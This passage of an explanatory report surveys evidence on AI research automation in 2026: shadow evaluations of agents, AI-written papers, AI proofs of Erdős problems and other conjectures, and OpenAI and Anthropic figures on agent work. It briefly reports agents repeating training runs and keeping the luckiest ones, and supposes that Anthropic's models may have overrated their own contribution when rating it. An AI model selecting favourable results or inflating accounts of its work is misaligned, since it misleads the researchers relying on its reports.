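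To check whether OpenClaw had caused these problems, Kirgis and colleagues gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left almost 100 hours unused. It switched between hypotheses for most of that time and began larger experiments on one of them only when most of the money was gone. It found a dataset with real changes, which were better than the artificial ones Opus 4.8 had mostly used. But like Opus 4.8, it ran experiments that were too small and ended with a negative finding and no new contribution. The two models, from different companies, managed their budgets in opposite ways but had similar trouble with the research.

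Both models now have successors, and near-zero scores on the esoteric programming languages lasted only months. Kirgis and colleagues plan more shadow evaluations with Opus 5 and Fable 5. They could not use Fable 5 at first because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits are also a reason to treat Fable 5's poor result in Epoch's test with some caution.

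A little evidence about newer models comes from a different kind of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own operations, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Those tasks were not AI research projects, so we can't infer from the result how the same models would do in a shadow evaluation.

### Ideas before and after the experiments

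Other researchers have studied ideas separately from the work of testing them. In 2024, Si and colleagues asked experts to compare research ideas written by a language model with ideas written by people, and the experts rated the model's as more novel. The sample was fairly small. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) puts the number of human ideas in such studies at around 50. Si and colleagues then had researchers carry out ideas of both kinds, and reported in 2025 that the model's advantage shrank or reversed.

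The models in those studies are now old, so the ratings are mainly of historical interest. But the comparison showed that an idea on paper can easily seem novel when nobody has to make it work. Perhaps people had avoided some of the model's ideas because they expected them to fail. Similarly, in the shadow evaluations, the original authors found the agents' first hypotheses interesting, but the agents then got little from them.

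An agent that could judge novelty well might at least discard its weaker ideas early. Schopf and Färber built a benchmark for this, RINoBench, from 1,381 ideas in papers submitted to the 2022 and 2023 editions of ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. About three reviewers had scored each paper's novelty, and Schopf and Färber kept only papers whose reviewers roughly agreed. The model gets a short description of the idea, along with the titles and abstracts of related papers, and must score the idea's novelty from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel) and explain the score.

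*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested six models on the benchmark's 277 test ideas. The models' scores differed from the reviewers' by 0.8 to 1.0 points on average, while a program that always answered 3 would be off by about 0.86. The models mostly chose 3 or 4 and almost never recognised the ideas that reviewers had placed at either extreme. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to each of the five scores, at 17.1. Choosing scores at random would get about 18.

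The models' explanations were much better than their scores. Opus 4.5's explanations covered about 80 per cent of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 69 per cent of those about what was new. Opus 4.5 therefore found most of the relevant considerations but had trouble weighing them. The same thing happened in the shadow evaluations, where AI reviewers listed the most serious flaws alongside many minor ones and the agents treated them all as similarly important.

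Schopf and colleagues think the models hold more information about novelty than their scores show. They trained a simple classifier to predict the reviewers' score from an open model's internal activity at the end of its reasoning, and the best result rose to 25.2, which is still low. Some of that gain may come from learning how reviewers use the scale, although ordinary fine-tuning helped less. The benchmark is slightly unfair to the models because the reviewers had read whole papers, and reviewers can also misjudge novelty.

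This matters for proposals to train agents with AI reviewers instead of a score. Kirgis and colleagues suggest this might work, because their AI reviewers correctly rejected the drafts. But they point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally good. Someone would have to test the reviewers on both good and bad papers before using them to train agents.

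### Papers that reviewers accepted

Reviewers have sometimes accepted papers written by AI. The best-known examples come from the AI Scientist, a system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in 2024. It generates ideas, writes code, runs experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. In March 2026 *Nature* published the developers' article on the results of an improved version. Because the developers wrote that article, its acceptance is not evidence that the system can write papers *Nature* would publish.

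The Sakana team submitted three papers written by the AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR 2025. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, generally with a lower bar for acceptance. The reviewers did not know who had written the papers. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as it had agreed to do beforehand.

The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions. If the three manuscripts had been typical, we would expect about two to pass, with about a 22 per cent chance that one or none would. The result is therefore compatible with papers of average workshop quality or somewhat below. That was impressive for an automated system in 2025, but far below the standard that Nguyen and his fellow reviewers applied.

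Peer review is also erratic. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. A developer can exploit this by generating many papers and submitting the most promising ones, or by reporting only the acceptances. Sakana did disclose that two of its three manuscripts fell short of acceptance.

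The company Intology makes the stronger claim that the main ACL conference, a leading venue for research on language, accepted a paper by its system Zochi in 2025. People helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped answer the referees. They could have noticed and repaired weak arguments at any of these stages, so they deserve part of the credit for the paper's acceptance.

These acceptances don't contradict the two rejections. An agent can get a paper into a workshop, and occasionally a conference, and still fail to make progress on a question someone else chose. The AI Scientist could also pick a topic that suited it, whereas the shadow evaluations required an answer to a particular question. A laboratory needs both kinds of work, but when a problem is holding up its next model, it usually can't switch to an easier problem.

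### Where research judgement breaks down

The original authors were impressed with the agents' literature reviews, but Kirgis and colleagues thought the final papers engaged with earlier work only superficially. The agents' paper on personality traits cited 16 works, compared with 52 in the human paper, and their detector paper cited 36, compared with 69 in the human one.

The agents' first hypotheses resembled those the original authors started with. This is good evidence that an agent can find a sensible way to start on a question it has not seen before. It is weaker evidence that an agent can invent new ideas, since two informed researchers may start with the same hypothesis because both drew it from the literature.

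The agents were best at running experiments. They ran hundreds and dealt with nearly every technical fault without help, including a missing directory that kept crashing four rented machines. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The collaborators were more accurate about the research itself, giving a median 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept.

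The record on interpretation is mixed. When a test on a second tabular model seemed to reverse the detector paper's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. But it did not question the paper's overall argument as carefully.

The agents' clearest weakness was changing course. They repeated experiments and added checks when reviewers complained, but neither agent abandoned its approach and started again. They rarely handed the question to a subordinate agent that didn't know about the failed attempts, though they could have. Fable 5 showed a similar weakness when Kirgis and colleagues asked it to improve the agents' set-up after some trial runs. It made broad changes based on a single case. In the optimizer contest, by contrast, Fable 5 had successfully retried rejected ideas, but every run there produced a score it could use to check whether the change had helped.

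The co-authors disagree about the cause. Some see a lack of creativity, and others see poor reasoning or "epistemic lock-in", an inability to let go of an early conclusion. If agents get locked in, software that regularly forces a fresh start might help a lot, as Lu's criticism suggests. But if they have run out of good ideas, fresh starts will mostly produce the old ones again. An experimenter could test this by starting ten agents separately on the detector question and counting how many different approaches they try.

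The shadow evaluations did not test whether agents can choose a question worth answering, because people supplied both questions. Sayash Kapoor, a leader of the study, calls this ability "research taste" and says in the *Nature* story that Huxiu translated that his team did not assess it. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter he writes with Arvind Narayanan, describes plans to repeat the evaluations regularly and include "adversarial collaborators" who expect a different result. The agents will still start from questions that good researchers have already judged worth months of their time.

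## Do the mathematical results of 2026 show that models can do new research?

The results of 2026 show that models can do new research in mathematics. That year, models solved problems that specialists had worked on for decades, and at least one solution introduced a method that mathematicians then used elsewhere. It is much less certain that the same models would do as well in AI research, because a program can check whether a proof is correct but not whether an idea for building a better model is right.

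### From old papers to new proofs

Much of the evidence concerns problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website. In September 2026, the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

The first big claim about the Erdős problems was a mistake. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved ones. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, as SoylentNews recounts. GPT-5 had found the answers in papers he had missed, which was a useful literature search but not new mathematics. OpenAI's researchers admitted the error and deleted most of their posts.

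Something similar happened that Christmas, when Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two enthusiasts in their early twenties, posted a model's solution to Problem 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the pair kept going, and on 4 January 2026 they had a proof of Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. Erdős's wording was ambiguous, and a second proof two days later settled the version that people thought he meant. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls Problem 728 the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously and for which nobody could find an earlier solution.

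In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) play down many of the solutions that followed. Mathematicians had forgotten many of these problems until the website revived them, and small changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them. Such problems are new only in the weakest sense, as unseen instances of a known kind.

Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, has a different reservation. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out how many attempts they made and how much people helped (Tao, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, 2026). Published papers have the same bias. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, and 510 of the problems (71 per cent) were labelled as fully resolved. That percentage isn't a success rate, because few people write papers about failed attempts.

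Tao prefers the evidence from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but never posted online. In the second batch, four AI systems tried ten problems, and expert referees passed at least one solution for seven of them. Epoch's hidden-method test has a similar design, but agents did poorly on it, so models seem far better at matching hidden human work in mathematics than in AI research. However, the First Proof problems had short proofs, and a problem counted as solved if any one of the four systems solved it.

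### How a proof checker replaces a judge

An expert has to read a proof written in English before anyone can rely on it. Reviewers had to check an OpenAI model's solutions to the ten problems in First Proof's first batch to find out which were correct, and they accepted about five (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*).

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes most of this work. A very small Lean proof looks like this:

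`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The statement before `:=` is that the order of addition doesn't matter. The proof comes after it, and here it only cites a fact from Lean's library. A small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

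An agent can use Lean to search on its own. It writes a proof, reads the errors, revises, and stops when Lean accepts the result. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being correct and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one correct proof in *n* attempts is then

1 − 0.99^*n*,

which is about 95 per cent for 300 attempts. The agent can be wrong 299 times at no cost except computing.

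This works only because Lean almost never accepts a bad proof. If 100 out of 10,000 attempts were correct, a test that passed all of them but also passed 5 per cent of the wrong ones would accept 495 wrong results. About five out of six accepted results would then be false. Epoch's agents had this problem when they repeated training runs and kept the luckiest ones.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the meaning of the original question. This matters for judging the results of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes as a combination of Gemini-based agents and tools such as Lean. In May 2026 its developers reported that it had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine formal statements belonged to seven problems, and the system had unambiguously resolved four of them.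 For the other three, it had settled a variant or only some of the parts, or the answer depended on how one reads the question.

AlphaProof Nexus had also settled 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, or 9 per cent. In *OEIS Open* (2026), Adamczewski gave the same conjectures to ordinary language models with access to Lean and a budget of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30 per cent and GPT-5.5 26 per cent. So a system doesn't have to be built specially for mathematics to settle such conjectures, although many of them may be of little interest to mathematicians.

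### Sixty-eight difficult problems

Bloom chose 68 open conjectures to test what models can do with problems that matter. Solving any one of them would earn a person a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access or human help, and had to write their proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none.

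Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, mostly with larger budgets, and it solved three more. The table covers all its attempts. (A graph here is a set of points with lines, called edges, between some of them.)

| Problem | Question, roughly | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of *n* whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2^*n*? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
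| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours however close its finite parts are to needing only two? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Do the sums of pairs from *n* numbers always involve far more than log *n* different primes? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does a graph with enough edges contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Is every fraction between 1 and 2 the exponent in a rule for how many edges a graph can have without some fixed pattern? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

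Astra made between two and five full attempts at 56 of the other 63 conjectures, 172 attempts in total, and solved none of them. Repetition therefore helps less than the formula above suggests, because attempts by the same model aren't independent. Most problems seem to be either within the model's reach or well beyond it. Including failed attempts, the cost was about $44,000 for each of the five solutions.

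The requirement to use Lean probably lowers the scores. In May, an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof. The later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. The results have also changed quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them by an unreleased OpenAI model.

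### A proof about trees

The proof of Problem 548 is fairly easy to follow. A tree is a connected graph without loops. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* points, as long as *n* is at least *k*. For *k* = 3 the only tree is a path through three points, so the conjecture is that if there are more than *n*/2 edges, two of them must share a point. This is obvious, since *n* points are only enough for *n*/2 separate edges. The general case stayed open for more than 60 years.

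Astra's proof calculates the same total in two ways. For each of the *n*! possible orders of the *n* points in a row, it counts the neighbours of the first point (the points that share an edge with it), then adds up these counts. Each point comes first in (*n* − 1)! orders, and the neighbour counts of all the points add up to 2*m*, where *m* is the number of edges, because every edge has two ends. The total is therefore 2*m*(*n* − 1)!.

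For the second count, go through the first point's neighbours from left to right. At each one, ask whether the part of the row up to that neighbour already contains a copy of the tree that starts from the first point. The proof shows, by building the tree up step by step, that the answer is "no" at most (*k* − 2)*n*! times in total. If the graph contains no copy of the tree, every answer is "no", so

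2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!, which gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2.

A graph with more edges than this must therefore contain the tree.

The limit on "no" answers is easy to check for a star, a tree in which one centre has edges to all *k* − 1 other points. The answer is "no" at the first *k* − 2 neighbours, and the next neighbour completes the star. The limit is harder to check for other trees.

Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". One could call it a new combination of known methods, since counting in two ways is a textbook technique, but mathematicians had that technique for all of those 60 years without finding the right thing to count.

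### What mathematicians have checked and accepted

The 18-page proof from May is the most widely accepted result. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI's model disproved this with tools from algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics distant from geometry. Nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, "without any hesitation".

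Within days, mathematicians used related techniques on other important problems, and four of them, including Bloom, disproved a version of another long-standing conjecture. This makes the original result the best candidate so far for a breakthrough by a model, at least within its field. The proof was in ordinary language, and the Lean version came later, so a model can find something important without writing in Lean.

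The status of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is more complicated. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen. About 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, and another model then translated it into Lean.

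The proof lets an outside force act on the fluid. Liu also reports a dispute over whether the Lean statement faithfully captures the question. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof qualifies for the prize only through a "controversial loophole", presumably because the official problem allows such a force. Mathematicians told NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a proof, written with a lot of help from AI, that does not use an outside force. Nobody had independently checked it when Liu wrote later that month.

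On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says they came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given to an unreleased model. If each group answers one problem, the model produced a result worth publishing for about one problem in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others.

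Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, and some to contain possibly serious errors. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Most of the collection is therefore plausible, but mathematicians have not yet accepted it.

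The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released the proof, found with Claude, on 20 November. It is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the next day the organisations behind Lean and its library certified both the statement and the proof. There is no readable version, since the written drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages.

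This is extremely strong evidence that the theorem is true, but it reveals little about how original the proof is. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports one number theorist's view that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. That could mean the proof is a very large combination of known methods, or that it contains new methods that nobody has yet identified in the code.

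### Who made the discovery?

Alpöge says that he steered the research, and that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him. He credits Claude with one specific idea, how long to make a chain of steps in the argument. OpenAI began work on its Navier–Stokes proof after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a related problem. The two later alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. The rumours alone were useful, because they suggested that a solution was within reach.

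A dispute in biology raises the same difficulty. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, a training cut-off does not guarantee that an idea came from the model, because the model can also use what researchers tell it. Claude may still have contributed an important step, but "helped to discover" could describe almost any division of the work. To find out what Claude contributed, someone would have to compare everything the scientists told it with what it added.

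Epoch fixed the questions in advance and gave the models no human guidance, so its test avoids most of these problems. The two official solutions from the test are therefore better evidence of independent ability than many of the more spectacular claims.

### From mathematics to AI research

Mathematics suits AI agents unusually well, partly because software can check proofs quickly. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one independent checker accepted all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof in just over three minutes. Experiments on large AI models take much longer, and their results are noisy. Erdős problems are also clear questions that somebody thought worth asking.

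*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and then joined OpenAI, as expecting AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics "within two years". It also describes his thought experiment about an oracle that can settle any statement but can't make definitions. A mathematician with this oracle would immediately ask it a thousand questions. Being able to ask so many questions would partly make up for poor judgement about which ones to ask. The same approach could work in AI research, but only for questions that small experiments can settle.

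Adamczewski and Bloom quote another mathematician, Daniel Litt, as saying that finding the statements of crucial lemmas is often "much more difficult than proving them". They add that their benchmark measures only how well models solve problems. If Litt is right, a model could solve every problem on Bloom's list and still be bad at leading a research project, though he and Tsimerman were both writing about mathematics.

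OpenAI's October release may contain some evidence against Litt's view. Several mathematicians found some of the questions in it so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the questions came from the model itself. OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked about this.

Tao gives another reason for caution. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he attributes AI's success in mathematics to the field's "very mature theories and textbooks". AI research has no comparable theory that predicts which design will train well. Karpathy has similar doubts about any work whose results are hard to measure.

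The little direct evidence on this question supports the doubters. Epoch AI's *AI in math* ranks Astra first on mathematics benchmarks in September but behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering, where answers can also be checked, by running tests. In Epoch's hidden-method test, the model that proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture failed to match a training technique, even though the paper describing that technique was probably in its training data. Neither comparison shows that the gap between mathematics and other work will last.

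*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an experiment proposed by the number theorist Peter Sarnak to distinguish inventing new theory from using old theory cleverly. He would give a theorem prover the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture but withhold all outside data and theory. Pierre Deligne's 1974 proof drew on a large body of modern geometry, so a prover that succeeded would have had to invent replacements for much of it. The equivalent in AI research would be to train a model only on text from before 2017 and see whether it could invent something as good as the Transformer. Its developers would also have to pay for every experiment it ran.

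## How much of the work of building frontier models can today's models do?

Today's models can do much of the coding, monitoring and troubleshooting at a frontier laboratory. OpenAI estimates that its agents finish nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. People still choose the research directions and supply most of the main ideas. Agents have probably made AI development faster. Anthropic's models write most of its code, but the company has not yet seen AI double its pace of development for any sustained period.

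Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which measured their own staff at work with their own products, and outsiders can't check most of it. But unlike the tests with hidden methods and unpublished questions, it covers the ordinary work of a laboratory, including the dull parts.

### More than sixty tasks

Economists who study automation in the United States often use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. Its descriptions are too vague for AI research. One task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could mean almost anything they do.

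Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a list of more than sixty tasks specific to frontier laboratories, sorted into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing methods, building code and datasets, running experiments and systems, analysing results, and communicating them. Running experiments and systems, for example, includes monitoring training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping the public service stable.

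Epoch also rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. At level 2, AI speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly does. At level 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, which Epoch calls "leads", it completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

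Epoch's researchers compiled the list from published work and brainstorming, and they describe the ratings as quite subjective. Counting tasks doesn't show how long each one takes. If models automated fifty short tasks and left ten long ones, most of the work would remain. The list also describes how people do research, and agents may not need every task on it, such as writing a memo that summarises results for colleagues.

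### Where OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, sorted the output of the company's coding agents into Epoch's six phases. Output grew in every phase between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and run monitoring have grown noticeably since then. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the output.

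The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* focused on how often agents complete a task on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

The rate depended heavily on the kind of work. The table sorts OpenAI's findings into Epoch's phases and adds some details from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the November report.

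| Phase | Work it covers | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Planning made up a minimal fraction of agents' output |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Agents had trouble planning experiments |
| Build | Code and datasets | Unaided success of 43% for research infrastructure, 29% for training and evaluation environments, 25% for inference and serving code |
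| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, outside work | 58% |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, decisions | 69% |

Agents are well suited to monitoring training runs. A run continuously produces numbers such as the loss and the speed, and an agent can compare them with those of a healthy run at any hour. OpenAI's Aidan Clark said the company had used earlier models to oversee the training of GPT-6 Astra, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI випустила GPT-6 Astra*. Launching a run is perhaps harder because the code, data, settings and hardware all have to work together, and one mistake can spoil the run.

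The low rate for inference and serving code is more surprising. This is the software that runs finished models for users, and most of the work on it is engineering, not new science. A program can also check much of this work by measuring the code's speed and comparing its output with the old version's. If agents failed only at new ideas or at work that a program can't check, they should do fairly well here.

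A likely explanation is that the code is unlike anything public. The software that serves models at a frontier laboratory has to fit the company's own systems and get the most out of particular chips, so the setting is unfamiliar even when the methods are well known. Karpathy's agents had the same trouble with nanochat. Another possible explanation is that small errors have greater consequences in such software, so engineers may accept less of an agent's work. OpenAI could tell these explanations apart by grading its tasks for novelty and comparing familiar and new work of the same length.

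Agents have taken over some of the troubleshooting. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel where they took their questions instead.

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, had already told a reporter that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors*. But a system can meet OpenAI's definition without usually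 succeeding at tasks that take days, and the success rates on shorter tasks make this one look unreliable. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and in October agents still failed to complete about two thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided.

### How OpenAI estimated success

OpenAI's September figures came from records of real work rather than a test. A classifier, itself an AI agent, examined the records to determine whether the agent had done what the researcher asked. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. The task lengths are also estimates, since no person was timed doing most of the tasks. The November report updated this method.

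Counting only tasks with a known outcome probably makes the agents look better, because it is easier to tell whether a training run started or code worked than whether an analysis reached the right conclusion. Some apparent successes may also be failures. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Other biases make agents look worse than they are. Researchers sometimes give ambiguous instructions or ask for something impossible, and tools sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards to allow for these problems.

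The rise from March to October is also hard to interpret, because staff could change which tasks they delegated. Suppose that agents complete 80 per cent of easy tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones. If half the tasks are easy, the overall rate is 50 per cent. If researchers learn what agents are good at and make 70 per cent of their requests easy ones, the rate rises to 62 per cent although the agents haven't improved. If they grow more ambitious and make 70 per cent hard ones, it falls to 38 per cent. OpenAI warns that the mix may have changed, and thinks that staff now delegate more high-level and longer work, in which case the figures would understate the improvement.

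Sorting tasks by length only partly solves this problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. But a change in what people delegate would have to be very large to double the success rate by itself, and the same agents have also improved on outside tests, so a real improvement is likely.

Most other figures from inside OpenAI measure how much staff use agents. At list prices, the median researcher used about $600 worth a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. The October rate would come to around $600,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth used at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that agent output for the typical research employee has risen 124-fold since December. These figures don't show how much useful research resulted, since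 an agent can produce a lot of text overnight without making progress.

### Who supplied the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra?

The researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas. Two years later, OpenAI's staff gave a similar account of their recent models. According to the Russian summary of the November report, they credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

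The answers varied by team. Post-training and safety researchers attributed all the main ideas to people, though models had helped implement them. Pre-training researchers said they had worked out some solutions with Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

The difference may come from the kind of feedback each team gets. Pre-training researchers have an unusually convenient measure, the loss, and can try many ideas on small models before using a large one. This makes pre-training resemble the NanoGPT speedrun, in which agents found real improvements. It is much harder to measure whether a model has become more honest, or whether a safeguard would hold against an attack nobody has thought of. Post-training fits this explanation less well, since some of its tasks have checkable answers.

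Such testimony has limits. People may remember their own contributions better than an agent's, or forget that an agent's remark prompted an idea they later developed. They may also credit an agent with an idea it took from a published paper. The recollections also concern past work. Researchers must have settled many of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra well before its release in September, at a time when their agents were weaker.

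OpenAI's staff also believed they were better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pre-training researcher agreed that humans were better at choosing ideas but was not at all sure this would last. Agents in the shadow evaluations had poor research judgement, but their first hypotheses were plausible, so an agent might contribute a good idea to pre-training long before it could run the project.

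### Anthropic's three figures

Anthropic's figures differ widely because each measures something different. The largest is for code. Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared code base in May. A person may still have decided what that code should do, corrected it and approved it.

The second figure covers research work as a whole. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of the work while people supervise, which seems close to level 4 on Epoch's scale. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and they could have overrated their own contribution.

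The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months may exaggerate how suddenly Claude's ability changed, because the figure depends on a threshold. If Claude was already doing large chunks of many tasks in February, at level 3, a moderate improvement could have moved them all past the threshold at about the same time. The figure would then have jumped even though the time people saved grew gradually.

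The third figure is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has not reported that AI has doubled its rate of progress for a sustained period. Naam writes that the company expects this to happen soon.

### From faster tasks to faster progress

These three figures are compatible. If AI does a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*), by Amdahl's law. In a hypothetical laboratory where agents do 60 per cent of the work ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is about 2.2, and even infinitely fast agents would raise it only to 1/0.4, or 2.5. To go ten times as fast overall, the laboratory would have to speed up at least 90 per cent of the work.

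Given this formula, it is unsurprising that Anthropic has not seen a sustained doubling. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest went at its old pace, the whole would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude also helps with much of the other 74 per cent. If that part went 1.3 times as fast and the 26 per cent that Claude does itself went ten times as fast, the whole would go about 1.7 times as fast. These last two speeds are invented, and both calculations assume that Anthropic's percentage corresponds to a share of working time.

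Failed attempts reduce the gain further. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability *q*, checking its work takes a fraction *c* of the time a person would need to do the task, and a person does the whole task after a failure. The average human time is then *c* + (1 − *q*) times what it was. If *c* is 0.1, people would be about 1.6 times as fast at two-to-four-hour tasks, given OpenAI's 46 per cent success rate on them. They would be 3.2 times as fast at the success rate for monitoring, and less than 1.2 times as fast at the rate for inference and serving code.

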